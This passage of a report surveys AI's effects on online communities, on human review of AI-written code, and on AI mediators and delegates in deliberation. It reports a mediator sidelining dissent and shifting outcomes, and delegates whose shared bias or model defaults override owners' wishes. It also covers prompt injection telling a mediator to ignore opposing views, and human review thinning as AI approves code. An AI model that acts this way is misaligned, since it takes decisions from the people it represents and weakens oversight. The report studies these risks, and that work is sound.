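The site may also be losing its best contributors. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) reports that Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland tracked 24,304 contributors over 17 months and found that those with high reputations withdrew at an accelerating rate. Ching argues in InfrastructureNews' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar* (2026) that experts feel less valued when AI can produce expert-looking answers instantly. This explanation is somewhat doubtful because the withdrawal sped up during 2022, and ChatGPT came out only on 30 November that year.

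### What private answers leave out

Answers on Stack Overflow are public, and so are the objections to them. Suppose a software update makes an answer outdated. The first reader who notices can add a comment, and the next 500 readers will see it. If those 500 people instead ask an AI assistant that repeats the outdated answer, each has to discover the fault alone. Correcting the assistant usually helps nobody else.

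Readers who leave also stop seeing where programmers disagree. Two competing answers, each with votes and critical comments, show that a question isn't settled. An assistant can list arguments on both sides, but its user can't see who has tried each solution or what happened when they did. If the assistant gives thousands of people the same bad advice, they may never learn that others had the same problem.

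Cornelißen describes a similar loss within companies. One colleague would once have posted a solution for the rest, but now five may each ask an assistant the same question and get slightly different answers. Beginners also lose the chance to learn a subject by reading other people's questions. Cornelißen recommends that teams write down any solution that took more than five minutes to find, and that users of open-source software ask their questions in public forums.

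The loss of public questions and answers could also affect AI. Han and colleagues note that early open models, such as Meta's LLaMA, trained on data from Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. ELTE KRTK, a Hungarian research institute, warns that conversations with AI do not add to the public pool of knowledge. An AI company may be able to train on its own users' conversations, but its competitors and the public usually can't see them. When people ask an AI instead of posting publicly, the company that runs it can therefore gain an advantage from knowledge that would otherwise have been shared.

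AI models have become much better at programming since 2022, even though new questions on Stack Overflow nearly vanished. Models can also learn from documentation, existing code and the results of running programs. The lack of new questions is more likely to matter for new software with poor documentation. Cornelißen considers it an open question whether models can make up for the missing discussions about such software.

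### Wikipedia's slower decline

Wikipedia has lost readers to AI too, but far fewer. In January 2026, Pew Research Center cited a Wikimedia Foundation estimate that human page views had fallen by roughly 8% in a year. Bots, including AI companies' crawlers, made more than 88 billion page views in 2025.

Search engines that summarise Wikipedia account for part of the loss. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) estimates that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, reduce visits to English Wikipedia by about 100 million a month. Southern (2026), in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*, reports a University of Washington estimate of about 5% fewer visits from search, and Google's objection to how the effect was measured.

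AI is not the only cause of Wikipedia's decline. Henner (2026) calculates in *Wikipedia at 25* that page views fell by 9% between 2016 and the start of 2026 while the internet grew by 83%, so the site was falling behind the internet's growth long before ChatGPT.

The number of Wikipedia editors has been falling for even longer. In *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System*, Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026) studied English Wikipedia from 2001 to July 2025. Edits peaked around 2007, and by their calculation the number of people who edit articles each month has since dropped by 69%. Fewer newcomers arrive, and the most active 1% of editors do a growing share of the work on articles.

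Reeves and colleagues found that ChatGPT's release had little lasting effect on discussion and governance on Wikipedia. Edits to policy and project pages immediately fell by 22% relative to article edits, but the long-term trend did not change. Because they used article editing as the baseline, they could not tell whether AI had reduced it. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) examined articles directly and found that those most similar to what ChatGPT writes lost views compared with other articles. They may also have received fewer edits, especially if they were new, but that result was inconclusive.

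Public argument has survived better on Wikipedia than on Stack Overflow. Reeves and colleagues found that 9.2% of active editors took part in discussions about articles in June 2025, close to the peak of 9.7%. New editors have become more active in these discussions since 2022.

### Who controls the rules

In March 2026, after long and sometimes heated debate, English Wikipedia's editors banned text generated by language models from articles. InternetUA's *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті* (2026) describes two exceptions. Editors may use AI to improve their own writing, as long as they do not insert generated passages, and to help with translation.

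Volunteers enforce these rules by undoing edits and blocking accounts. They blocked an AI agent called TomWikiAssist for editing without permission. Since August 2025, administrators have also been able to delete some AI-written pages, such as those that cite nonexistent sources, without the usual week of discussion. A person who checks and rewords AI text can probably still evade the ban. The rules allow some automation, and bots make about 15% of all Wikipedia contributions.

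Stack Overflow also banned AI-generated posts soon after ChatGPT's release, but its volunteers share power with a company. In 2023, volunteers went on strike over the company's policy on AI content. In 2024, the company agreed to supply the site's knowledge to OpenAI, and it has since launched a version of the site where AI agents exchange solutions. It also sells businesses a tool that organises their internal knowledge for employees and AI. These products could make the company less dependent on new volunteers, which fits the disempowerment argument that organisers respond less to members whose work they no longer need. But the company says it turned towards business customers several years ago, so AI may not be the main reason for the shift.

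Self-government appears to give Wikipedia's editors more influence over what their site publishes than Stack Overflow's contributors have, but it probably doesn't explain why more of them stayed. Reddit, like Stack Overflow, is run by a company, yet its developer communities held up in the early data. An encyclopedia also differs from a question-and-answer site in many other ways.

Few Wikipedia editors use this influence. Reeves and colleagues found that the share of active editors who work on policy and project pages had fallen from a peak of 9.7% to 3.5% by June 2025. The share who take part in discussions attached to those pages had fallen from 7% to 0.8%. The community can still make binding rules, but it relies on a small group to write and defend them.

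Editors also have little control over how others use their work outside Wikipedia, because the articles' open licence lets anyone reuse them. Editors can keep AI-written text out of an article about a war, for example, but they can't decide how a chatbot summarises the article for people who never open it. Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales wants AI companies to pay for the load they put on its servers, and says that several large technology companies have signed agreements.

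## Human reviewers of AI-written software

Wikipedia's editors banned AI-written text, but many software companies encourage AI-written code. Their developers write less code and do more reviewing. Reviewers with the formal authority to reject a change have little influence over it if they lack the time to understand it.

### From request to release

Developers usually keep a project's code in a shared repository on a platform such as GitHub. Someone files an issue describing a fault or a missing feature. A developer edits a separate copy of the code, saves the edits in batches called commits and opens a pull request to propose adding them to the project. Other developers read it, ask for corrections and eventually merge it into the main code. The team packages merged work into releases for users and then has to maintain it.

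*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes three generations of AI tools, each of which took on more of these steps. Autocomplete, which became widespread in 2022, suggests code as a developer types. Since early 2025, agents have been able to edit many files and run tests while a developer supervises. Autonomous agents, which followed in May 2025, can take an issue and return a finished pull request.

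AI companies now sell AI reviewers too. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) reported that Anthropic launched a set of reviewing agents in November 2026. A week later, *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026) described a service in which eight AI agents review one pull request. If all eight run on the same model, they will probably miss many of the same faults.

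| Role | What people still do | What AI now does |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing | File issues and write some of the code | Writes pull requests, sometimes for problems nobody reported |
| Selecting what gets attention | Decide which pull requests to read | Sorts the queue on some projects |
| Judging | Review and approve | Reviews most pull requests at some companies and approves some |
| Carrying out | Merge and release | Writes, tests and repairs code |
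| Setting goals and rules | Decide what the software is for and who may contribute | No formal part |

### The verification bottleneck

Code review once kept pace with code writing because senior engineers could read code faster than junior engineers could write it, as Osmani (2026) explains in *Agentic Code Review*. Engineers also learned how the whole system worked by reading one another's changes. An agent can now write a thousand lines in less time than a person needs to read a paragraph. A group has a verification bottleneck when AI produces work faster than people can check it.

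Suppose a team has 60 hours a week for review and receives 120 pull requests, so each gets 30 minutes. AI then doubles the number to 240. The team can cut the time for each to 15 minutes, find another 60 hours a week of reviewers' time, let AI review half of them, or reject some without reading them. If it does none of these, the backlog grows by 120 a week, and after ten weeks the team has ten weeks of reviewing to catch up on.

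A bottleneck also limits how much finished software the extra code produces. Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub before and after they adopted AI tools, and compared them with similarly active developers a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of all three generations of tools.

| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
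| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. If that earlier output grows by a factor A and human effort stays the same, the stage's own output grows by a factor of

[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ.

Here θ is the percentage by which the stage's output rises when the earlier output rises by 1%. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of the earlier output can replace human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, so ρ is −3. If θ is 0.5, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%.

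Part of the gap between code and releases has a simpler cause. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, notes that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for autonomous agents, because those agents can't release software directly. More releases may not mean more useful software. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet.

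The model also assumes that AI's output is useless until a person has reviewed it. A company can escape the bottleneck by no longer requiring that review.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when AI was writing about 90% of them. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. The study attributes a roughly 1.5-fold increase in pull requests to developers' own use of AI. The rest of the increase affected all developers at once,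 so the study could not determine how much of it came from AI.

The company's total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer's load doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
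| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests before the target, there were about 310 afterwards. By these percentages, the number with written human comments rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many without comment as before.

Human review also became slower. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. Before the increase, 90% of merged pull requests with human comments finished the whole process within about 63 hours. This 90th-percentile time peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. These figures include waiting, so they don't measure how long anyone spent reading. The company kept up mainly by letting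 more work bypass human reviewers.

The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones, called reverts, did not rise. He and colleagues estimate that each developer's reverts grew to 1.4 times their earlier number, while all pull requests grew to 1.8 times. A team that started with 10 reverts in 1,000 pull requests would end with 14 in 1,800, so its revert rate would fall from 1% to about 0.8%.

### Reviews by AI elsewhere

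The company had generous AI budgets and many new repositories, so its experience may be unusual. AI does a smaller share of the reviewing across GitHub as a whole. In March 2026, GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reported that the site's own AI reviewer did more than one in five code reviews there.

AI reviews AI-written code more often than people do. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) studied about 33,600 agent-written pull requests in popular repositories and found that about 61% had no recorded review. Of those with a recorded review, AI alone reviewed 59%, people alone reviewed 10%, and both reviewed the rest. Maintainers, the people who run a project and decide what to merge, may also have read some pull requests without leaving a comment.

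Some projects have since become stricter. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that, among public repositories that received agent-written pull requests, the share that merged all of them without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. AI may have written some of the new reviews.

AI reviewers do not seem to have cleared the queue of code waiting for review. For *Level Up!* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 people and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company. According to Pipeline Mag's *AI Review Bots Didn't Shorten the Pull Request Queue, Microsoft Study Finds* (2026), developers thought AI made their reviews faster and better, but those who used it had as much trouble keeping up as those who didn't.

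One possible reason is that quick reviews attract more submissions. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Tunc (2026) studied open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and improve, after they adopted GitHub's AI reviewer. Pull requests and maintainers' workload rose sharply at first. Human contributions later declined, but the increase in bots' contributions lasted. Reviews of human work became faster, while bots' pull requests took longer to review and merge.

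AI-written code may also need more correction. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from 718 firms and found that reviews took longer and more pull requests needed revision after firms adopted AI agents. But He and colleagues found no increase in rounds of revision at their company, so the effect may depend on how firms use AI and how strictly they review code.

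### Open-source projects set limits

Volunteer maintainers can't hire more reviewers when submissions double. Apache DataFusion, an open-source engine for querying data, had about 300 open pull requests in summer 2026 and 500 by mid-October. One account opened 12 in under three hours. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) reports that the project's maintainers had once felt that anyone who made the effort to contribute deserved a careful reply, but a pull request no longer showed that its author had made much effort.

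DataFusion now limits contributors who can't merge code to three finished pull requests open at once, so they have to choose which matter most. It declines work from agents without meaningful human oversight and closes pull requests more quickly when authors ignore comments or paste in an AI's replies. Contributors also have to run tests on their own computing allowance, because DataFusion's tests sometimes took more than seven hours to start.

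These rules protect human attention without banning AI, but the number of open pull requests was still climbing in December. Lamb also warns that maintainers increasingly approve code apparently because an AI agent approved it. In such cases AI makes the judgment, even though a person is still the reviewer.

### What a stable revert rate can hide

The revert rate in He and colleagues' study may have stayed stable because light human review is enough. AI reviewers examined most pull requests, and human reviewers may have caught few serious faults even before the change. He and colleagues also found that, after adjusting for how busy developers were, developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature.

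But a team reverts a change only if someone notices a fault, traces it to that change and decides that undoing it is easier than patching it. AI makes patching easier, so fewer faults may end in a revert. The number of bug fixes per developer grew to 2.6 times its earlier level, faster than pull requests as a whole. He and colleagues can't say whether the faults were old or came from AI, and conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop.

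Slow losses would be even harder to see. Suppose AI writes a billing system that nobody reads, and it works for two years. Its revert rate is zero, but when the tax rules change, no employee knows which parts to alter. Developers could ask AI to make the change, but someone would have to know the system well enough to notice if AI misunderstood the new rules. Developers already rely on compilers to produce machine code they never read, but a compiler follows fixed rules, and people can still read the source code it translates.

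Reviewers appear to be paying less attention to each line of code. In open-source AI research projects, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code fell by mid-2026 to 36% of the early 2024 rate, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). But reviewers may be working as hard as before, because the typical regular contributor was submitting 2.8 times as much code. The same number of comments spread over 2.8 times as much code would have lowered the rate to about 35%.

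*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) found that reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive after agents arrived. The same happened in repositories without agents, so agents may not have caused the change. Developers who worked with agents also tested their code slightly more.

Data on failures in live software would be more useful than data on reverts, but the available figures are weak. Hyrax (2026) cites a report by Faros AI in which incidents per pull request rose by 243% across 22,000 developers. The rise may be real, but Faros AI sells tools for monitoring engineering teams, so it benefits if companies worry about incidents.

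A company could test the two explanations by randomly assigning whole components of its software to either full human review or AI review with quick human approval. The components need to be whole because people build their understanding over many changes. After a year or more, the company could compare incidents, the time developers need to repair or extend the code without AI, and how well they predict what the code will do in unfamiliar cases. If quick approval is enough, both groups of components should do about equally well. If people are losing their understanding, repairs should become slower and predictions worse under quick approval, even if revert rates match. The company could also plant known faults in test copies to see which ones people catch and AI reviewers miss.

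### Choosing what to build

Fixing every fault would not ensure that the software does what people want. Lamb still sees much AI-written code that works but solves the wrong problem, or one nobody has, though human contributors make the same mistakes. Several contributors sent DataFusion patches for particular kinds of query, and each patch led to new bugs. The maintainers stopped accepting them and began work on a general design. That decision changed the direction of the project more than correcting each patch would have.

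People have the most direct control when they choose the problem and give it to an agent. If they instead give an instruction such as "find and fix bugs in open source projects", Lamb's example of a well-meant prompt that burdens maintainers, the AI decides what needs attention and people can only accept or reject what it proposes.

Even a clear request leaves choices to whoever writes the code. Suppose a shop asks for a 10% discount on orders over $100. An AI agent writing this feature has to decide whether delivery charges count towards the $100. If the agent also writes the tests, they will probably pass whichever reading it chose. A person can settle the question by writing one test that checks that an order with $95 of goods and $8 of delivery gets no discount.

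Such tests also make review easier. One DataFusion pull request began with more than 1,200 changed lines, including tests that were hard to follow. After Lamb asked for changes, the final version had 191 lines and clearly showed how the software's behaviour would change. The developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues also gave their highest ratings to strategies used before a human reviewer opens a pull request.

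None of these studies measured how often AI, rather than a person, first suggested the features that companies built. Companies could record whether AI or a person first suggested each feature, and how often people reject working code because they don't want what it does. If AI suggests most features and people reject only faulty code, AI will largely be deciding what software gets built, even if a person approves every release.

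## AI mediators and delegates in public deliberation

Deciding whether a town should close a street to cars is unlike checking whether code works, because no test can show the answer. Residents have to work out what they want, often after hearing one another's reasons. Political theorists call this process deliberation, and AI can play three roles in it.

| AI's position | What AI does | What people still do |
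|---|---|---|
| Mediator | Summarises people's views or drafts statements they might all accept | Write their views, criticise drafts and vote |
| Delegate | Speaks or votes for a particular person | Tell the delegate what they think and correct its mistakes |
| Simulated respondent | Answers as someone with a given profile might | Supply the survey answers that researchers use to check it |

### Why people want AI in deliberation

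In the early 2000s, critics objected that the US system for allocating donated kidneys was unfair to some patients. Experts, patients and doctors agreed on a new formula that patient groups and medical practitioners praised, but the process took 20 years. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show both the value of public deliberation and its main weakness.

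The political scientist James Fishkin identified a "trilemma" in which equal influence, in-depth discussion and mass participation are hard to achieve together. An election gives many people an equal say but doesn't require them to discuss anything. A citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen residents discuss an issue in depth, has room for very few. An online forum lets many people argue, but organised groups can dominate it. AI could ease this trade-off because it can read thousands of comments in the time a human moderator needs for a few.

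AI assistants could also let people express their views in more detail. A voter who likes one candidate's tax plan and another's energy policy has to choose between the two candidates. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) explores AI assistants that would help people take a position on each policy separately. These assistants could matter most to people who have no time to attend meetings or read proposals.

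### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe a procedure that takes about 15 minutes per question:

1. About five people each write a short private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
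2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts many possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, given that person's opinion.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the machine shows people the drafts that come out on top.
5. People rank these drafts themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
6. Each person writes a private critique of the winner. The machine uses the critiques to produce revised drafts, which people rank again.
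7. Each person chooses between the first winner and the revised one.

The voting rule prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. Like the bridging algorithm on Community Notes, the machine is designed to find text that people with different views will accept, but it uses predicted votes to choose what people see.

### Early results

Tessler and colleagues ran their experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. In 75 groups of six, one member acted as a human mediator and could earn a bonus for writing the statement the group liked best. The other five preferred the AI's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators were not professionals, so the result does not show that AI beats skilled mediators. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries.

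Group members also moved closer to agreement. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of members on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60 and one split three to two scores 20. The score rose by about eight points on average. One person joining the majority in a group of five raises it by 40 points, so the average effect was equivalent to one such change in every five discussions. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions showed no increase.

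In a virtual citizens' assembly, 200 people chosen to reflect the UK population used the machine to discuss nine issues. Support rose for reducing the prison population (from 60% to 75%), making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country (from 39% to 51%), and encouraging national pride (from 42% to 57%). Views on Brexit did not change.

A shift from 39% to 51% would reverse a majority vote, so it matters whether the AI mediator caused it by favouring one side. Tessler and colleagues found no clear link between the side a group's statements favoured and the direction its members moved. This is some evidence against bias, but everyone in the assembly used the same mediator, so the experiment cannot show whether a different one would have moved them in the same direction.

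### How a mediator can steer without voting

A mediator can influence a group by leaving something out. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) note in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* that participants in this procedure do not see one another's opinions or critiques. If one resident points out that a car-free street would cut off a clinic and no draft mentions it, the others may never hear the objection. The resident can repeat it in a critique, but Jarrett and colleagues observed that the mediator tends to disregard critiques that differ sharply from the rest. The original study found that revised statements gave minorities an average weight of 0.36, more than their 29% share of members, so the mediator may serve a sizeable minority better than a lone dissenter.

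"The council should reduce traffic" might win more support than "The council should close Mill Road to cars on Sundays", but the broader wording leaves officials to decide what to do. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of producing a group statement and found a trade-off between representing the participants well and being specific enough to act on. A mediator that seeks the widest agreement may therefore transfer influence from the group to whoever carries out its vague conclusion.

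The mediator also controls the agenda, meaning the options that reach the vote. Suppose nine residents disagree about an empty site.

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Park | Housing | Library |
| Three | Housing | Library | Park |
| Three | Library | Park | Housing |

The park beats housing, housing beats the library, and the library beats the park, each by six votes to three. A mediator that puts only two of these options to a vote therefore determines the winner, even though every resident votes freely and the winner gets two thirds of the votes. When the Habermas Machine writes 32 drafts and shows people a few, it uses a simulated election to eliminate most of the options before anyone has voted. Tessler, Evans and colleagues report that this simulated election contributed most to the high approval of the machine's statements, so removing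 it would remove much of the benefit.

Choosing the rule for combining predictions also involves a value judgment. Suppose the machine predicts that five people would rate one draft 9, 9, 9, 9 and 1 out of 10, and another 6, 6, 6, 6 and 5. A rule that maximises the average would select the first draft, while one that protects the least satisfied person would select the second. An earlier version of the system was tested with both kinds of rule. Participants could have chosen the rule, but in these experiments the researchers did.

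Some critics object to the goal of agreement itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never held that deliberation should aim at consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they consider the process fair.

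### Later trials and public use

A live experiment found signs that an AI steered groups even though it had no vote. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three discussed how to divide money among charities, with $7,200 in real donations at stake. Each discussion lasted five minutes. In the larger of two studies, some discussions had an AI facilitator and others had none.

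The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but they shifted the share of the money that some charities received by up to 5.5 percentage points. This analysis was exploratory, and with nine charities, some differences could be due to chance. Participants preferred discussions with a facilitator, mainly because they felt more included, although participation was no more equal. A council that judged an AI mediator by a satisfaction survey could therefore miss that it had shifted the outcome and had not made participation more equal.

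Participants can also try to steer the mediator through prompt injection, such as by hiding an instruction in their written opinion that tells it to ignore opposing views. Gudiño-Rosero tested such attacks on AI-written consensus statements and found that models that reason before answering resist them better.

Public consultations already use simpler tools. On the platform Pol.is, people vote on one another's short statements, and software groups participants by how they voted. In 2025, residents in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, used Pol.is to suggest and vote on ideas for the area's future. Google's Jigsaw unit used AI to help summarise the ideas, but residents had written and voted on them themselves, so anyone could compare the summary with the votes.

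Using AI may change who takes part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. If sceptics stay away, even a fair mediator will produce a statement that leaves out their views.

### How a delegate learns what someone wants

An AI mediator still needs people to write, read and vote, whereas an AI delegate can do these things while its owner is absent. Low and colleagues launched Habermolt, a public website, to study such delegates. By May 2026, it had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 delegates and 2,404 opinions.

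A Habermolt delegate interviews its owner and saves what it learns in a written profile. It looks for new deliberations at intervals the owner chooses, and joins one if it judges the profile sufficient. It then writes an opinion for its owner, ranks the proposed group statements and may add one of its own. Owners can edit anything their delegates have written, and the site recalculates the result.

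Delegates that relied on saved profiles wrote opinions that were more alike than those written after an interview on the topic. Their average similarity was 0.745, against 0.649 after an interview, on a scale where identical texts score 1. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Longer profiles did not make opinions more distinctive. The difference suggests that the delegates filled gaps in their knowledge with the underlying model's usual answer, though its size is uncertain because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews. This would homogenise opinions and give the model's developer influence that no participant had granted.

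Owners had full formal authority over what their delegates wrote, but they rarely used it. Only 8 of the 91 people whose site-hosted delegates had submitted opinions revised one, even though the site emailed users each week about an action that might misrepresent them. Some owners may have been satisfied with the opinions, and others may never have looked at them. When an owner corrected a profile, the delegate's past opinions in other deliberations stayed as they were.

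Gudiño-Rosero tested how often AI correctly predicts people's choices, using 8,719 choices that 267 volunteers made between pairs of policies during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Six AI models were trained on data from half the volunteers and predicted the choices of the rest from details such as age, education and political leaning. Four of them were right 69% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These four generally did better than a rule that assumed people always favour their own side's policies.

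These models were small or are now old, and they had not interviewed the people they represented, so a current delegate might do better. But all six predicted liberals' choices better than those of conservatives and centrists, and graduates' choices better than those of people without a degree. If delegates had the same weakness, some groups would lose more influence than others by using them.

Jarrett and colleagues argue that a good representative need not use the words of the person it represents, as long as the group reaches an equivalent outcome. They trained models to write critiques on people's behalf in the Habermas Machine procedure. Critiques from the better models led to final statements with nearly the same predicted approval as those based on people's own critiques. However, a poor delegate can pass this test if the person it represents has little influence to begin with. If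 the mediator ignores an unusual critique, replacing it with a bland one doesn't change the outcome.

### How accurate delegates can reverse a vote

Suppose 10,000 residents vote on whether to build a tram line, and 5,200 want it. Each has an AI delegate that votes as its owner wishes 90% of the time, so about 1,000 delegates vote wrongly, and the result depends on which side those errors favor.

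| | Yes | No | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| What residents want | 5,200 | 4,800 | Build |
| One in ten delegates errs on each side | 5,160 | 4,840 | Build |
| All 1,000 errors turn a yes into a no | 4,200 | 5,800 | Do not build |

The tram line loses if more than 600 of the 1,000 errors turn a yes into a no, even if the rest turn a no into a yes. If all 1,000 turn a yes into a no, the delegates can overturn any majority smaller than 60%.

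Testing the delegates one at a time might not reveal the danger of a bias they share. Suppose they all run on a model that is biased against public spending. Each might vote against its owner's wishes about a fifth of the time when the owner favours spending, and never when the owner opposes it. An owner who favours spending in about half of all votes would find that the delegate was right about 90% of the time.

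Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, gave two AI models the profiles of thousands of Americans who had reported their votes in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 presidential elections. The models predicted individual votes with about 85% accuracy, but their estimates of some demographic groups' vote shares were wrong by 10 percentage points or more. Asking a model several times and taking its most common answer did not help, because it repeated the same mistakes. Instructing a model to be fair could double the error in its estimate for a group.

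Using delegates from several companies would reduce the danger only if their models were biased in different directions. On Habermolt, some users ran their delegates elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, but these delegates' opinions were just as similar to one another as those of the site's own delegates.

### Following wishes or judging interests

People might want an AI representative to vote for what is good for them, even if they would have voted differently. Political theorists call a representative who does this a trustee. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches using 100 invented voter biographies. As a delegate, the AI predicted each person's vote. As a trustee, it scored how a yes or no vote would affect the person in the short and long term, then combined the scores.

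Suppose the AI gives a yes vote 40 points for the short term and 80 for the long term, and a no vote 60 and 50. If the short term has 80% of the weight, the no vote wins by 58 to 48. If the short term has 20%, the yes vote wins by 72 to 52. Whoever sets the weight can therefore change the vote without changing anything the person said.

When the AI gave most weight to the long term, average support for more immigration into the US rose from 59% to 92%, close to the models' default position. On questions where experts largely agree, such as limiting carbon emissions, the trustee votes moved towards the experts' view. The change was largest for Republican and low-income profiles. A trustee might help people who lack time to study an issue, but on questions of value it could replace their wishes with the model's default position. The voters were fictional, so we don't know whether real voters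 would accept the trustee's choice.

### Delegates in online organisations

AI delegates already vote in some decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). These online groups usually give members votes in proportion to the digital tokens they own, and software carries out many of the decisions. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) reports that AI agents on the UOMI Network vote on behalf of token holders under preset rules. Other AI tools for DAOs summarise proposals, recommend votes and draft new proposals. If one company's model did all of this, it would influence both which options members considered and how their delegates voted.

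*DAO-AI* (2025) tested an AI on 3,382 past proposals. Its simulated votes matched the final result 92.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the average human voter. The AI was good at picking the winning side, which is different from representing someone. A faithful delegate for a member who usually disagrees with the majority would match the final result less often.

Even a perfect delegate may give its owner little influence in these organisations. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites research on more than 370 proposals in two large DAOs, where as few as three to five voters could decide most votes. AI could raise turnout by saving members the work of reading proposals, but it could also concentrate power further if a few sophisticated agents dominated. No current DAO limits the share of votes that AI agents may hold. *QOC DAO* (2025) proposes starting with AI as an adviser and making it the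 main decision-maker once members trust it and oversight is in place.

Research on AI delegates for government decisions still consists mostly of experiments and simulations. A public system would have to verify that each delegate belonged to a real person, since anyone can create more AI agents.

### Simulated respondents

Pollsters and governments could also use AI to predict people's answers instead of contacting them, which can extend a small survey. When Gudiño-Rosero used answers from 5% of the Brazilian volunteers, about 13 people, to estimate how popular each policy was among all 267, the estimates explained about 30% of the variation in the true figures. Adding AI predictions for other volunteers raised this to about 75%. With answers from a quarter of the volunteers, adding predictions gained only 7 to 10 percentage points. A town that can afford few interviews might therefore benefit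 most, although the volunteers did not represent Brazil as a whole.

AI is much less reliable at telling individuals apart. Suppose 80% of residents want a new playground. An AI that predicts a yes from everyone is right 80% of the time but cannot identify any opponents. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested whether AI copies of real people, built from detailed personal data, could predict how those people differed. The data helped, but the predicted differences correlated only modestly with the real ones, about as strongly as height correlates with intelligence.

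Simulated groups can also be too uniform. Qi and colleagues describe earlier research in which ChatGPT reproduced Americans' average opinions, but its answers varied much less than real people's. A government that consulted only simulated residents could therefore underestimate how many people strongly opposed a plan. In research on the 2024 European Parliament elections, the accuracy of simulations also differed widely between countries and languages.

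Giving the AI more information about people doesn't always make its predictions more accurate. When Qi and colleagues removed gender from the voter profiles, the largest error for a gender group fell by 42% with Claude and 22% with Llama, apparently because the models had exaggerated the differences between men and women. Removing race increased the average error for racial groups by more than 40%. Researchers could tell which details helped only by comparing the predictions with real votes, so simulations still need to be checked by asking people.

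Some researchers would use simulated voters to fill in for people who don't vote. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) describes tests with more than 50,000 AI voters in 363 scenarios, including national elections and votes on how to spend public budgets. Voting methods designed to produce fairer results were less affected by the AI's errors than majority voting, but the paper still concludes that human participation is irreplaceable. A simulated vote might give some of the influence they wanted to people who abstain because the polling station is too far away, but it would override the decision of people who abstain because they find none of the options acceptable.

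## Legal duties and designs that keep people in deciding roles

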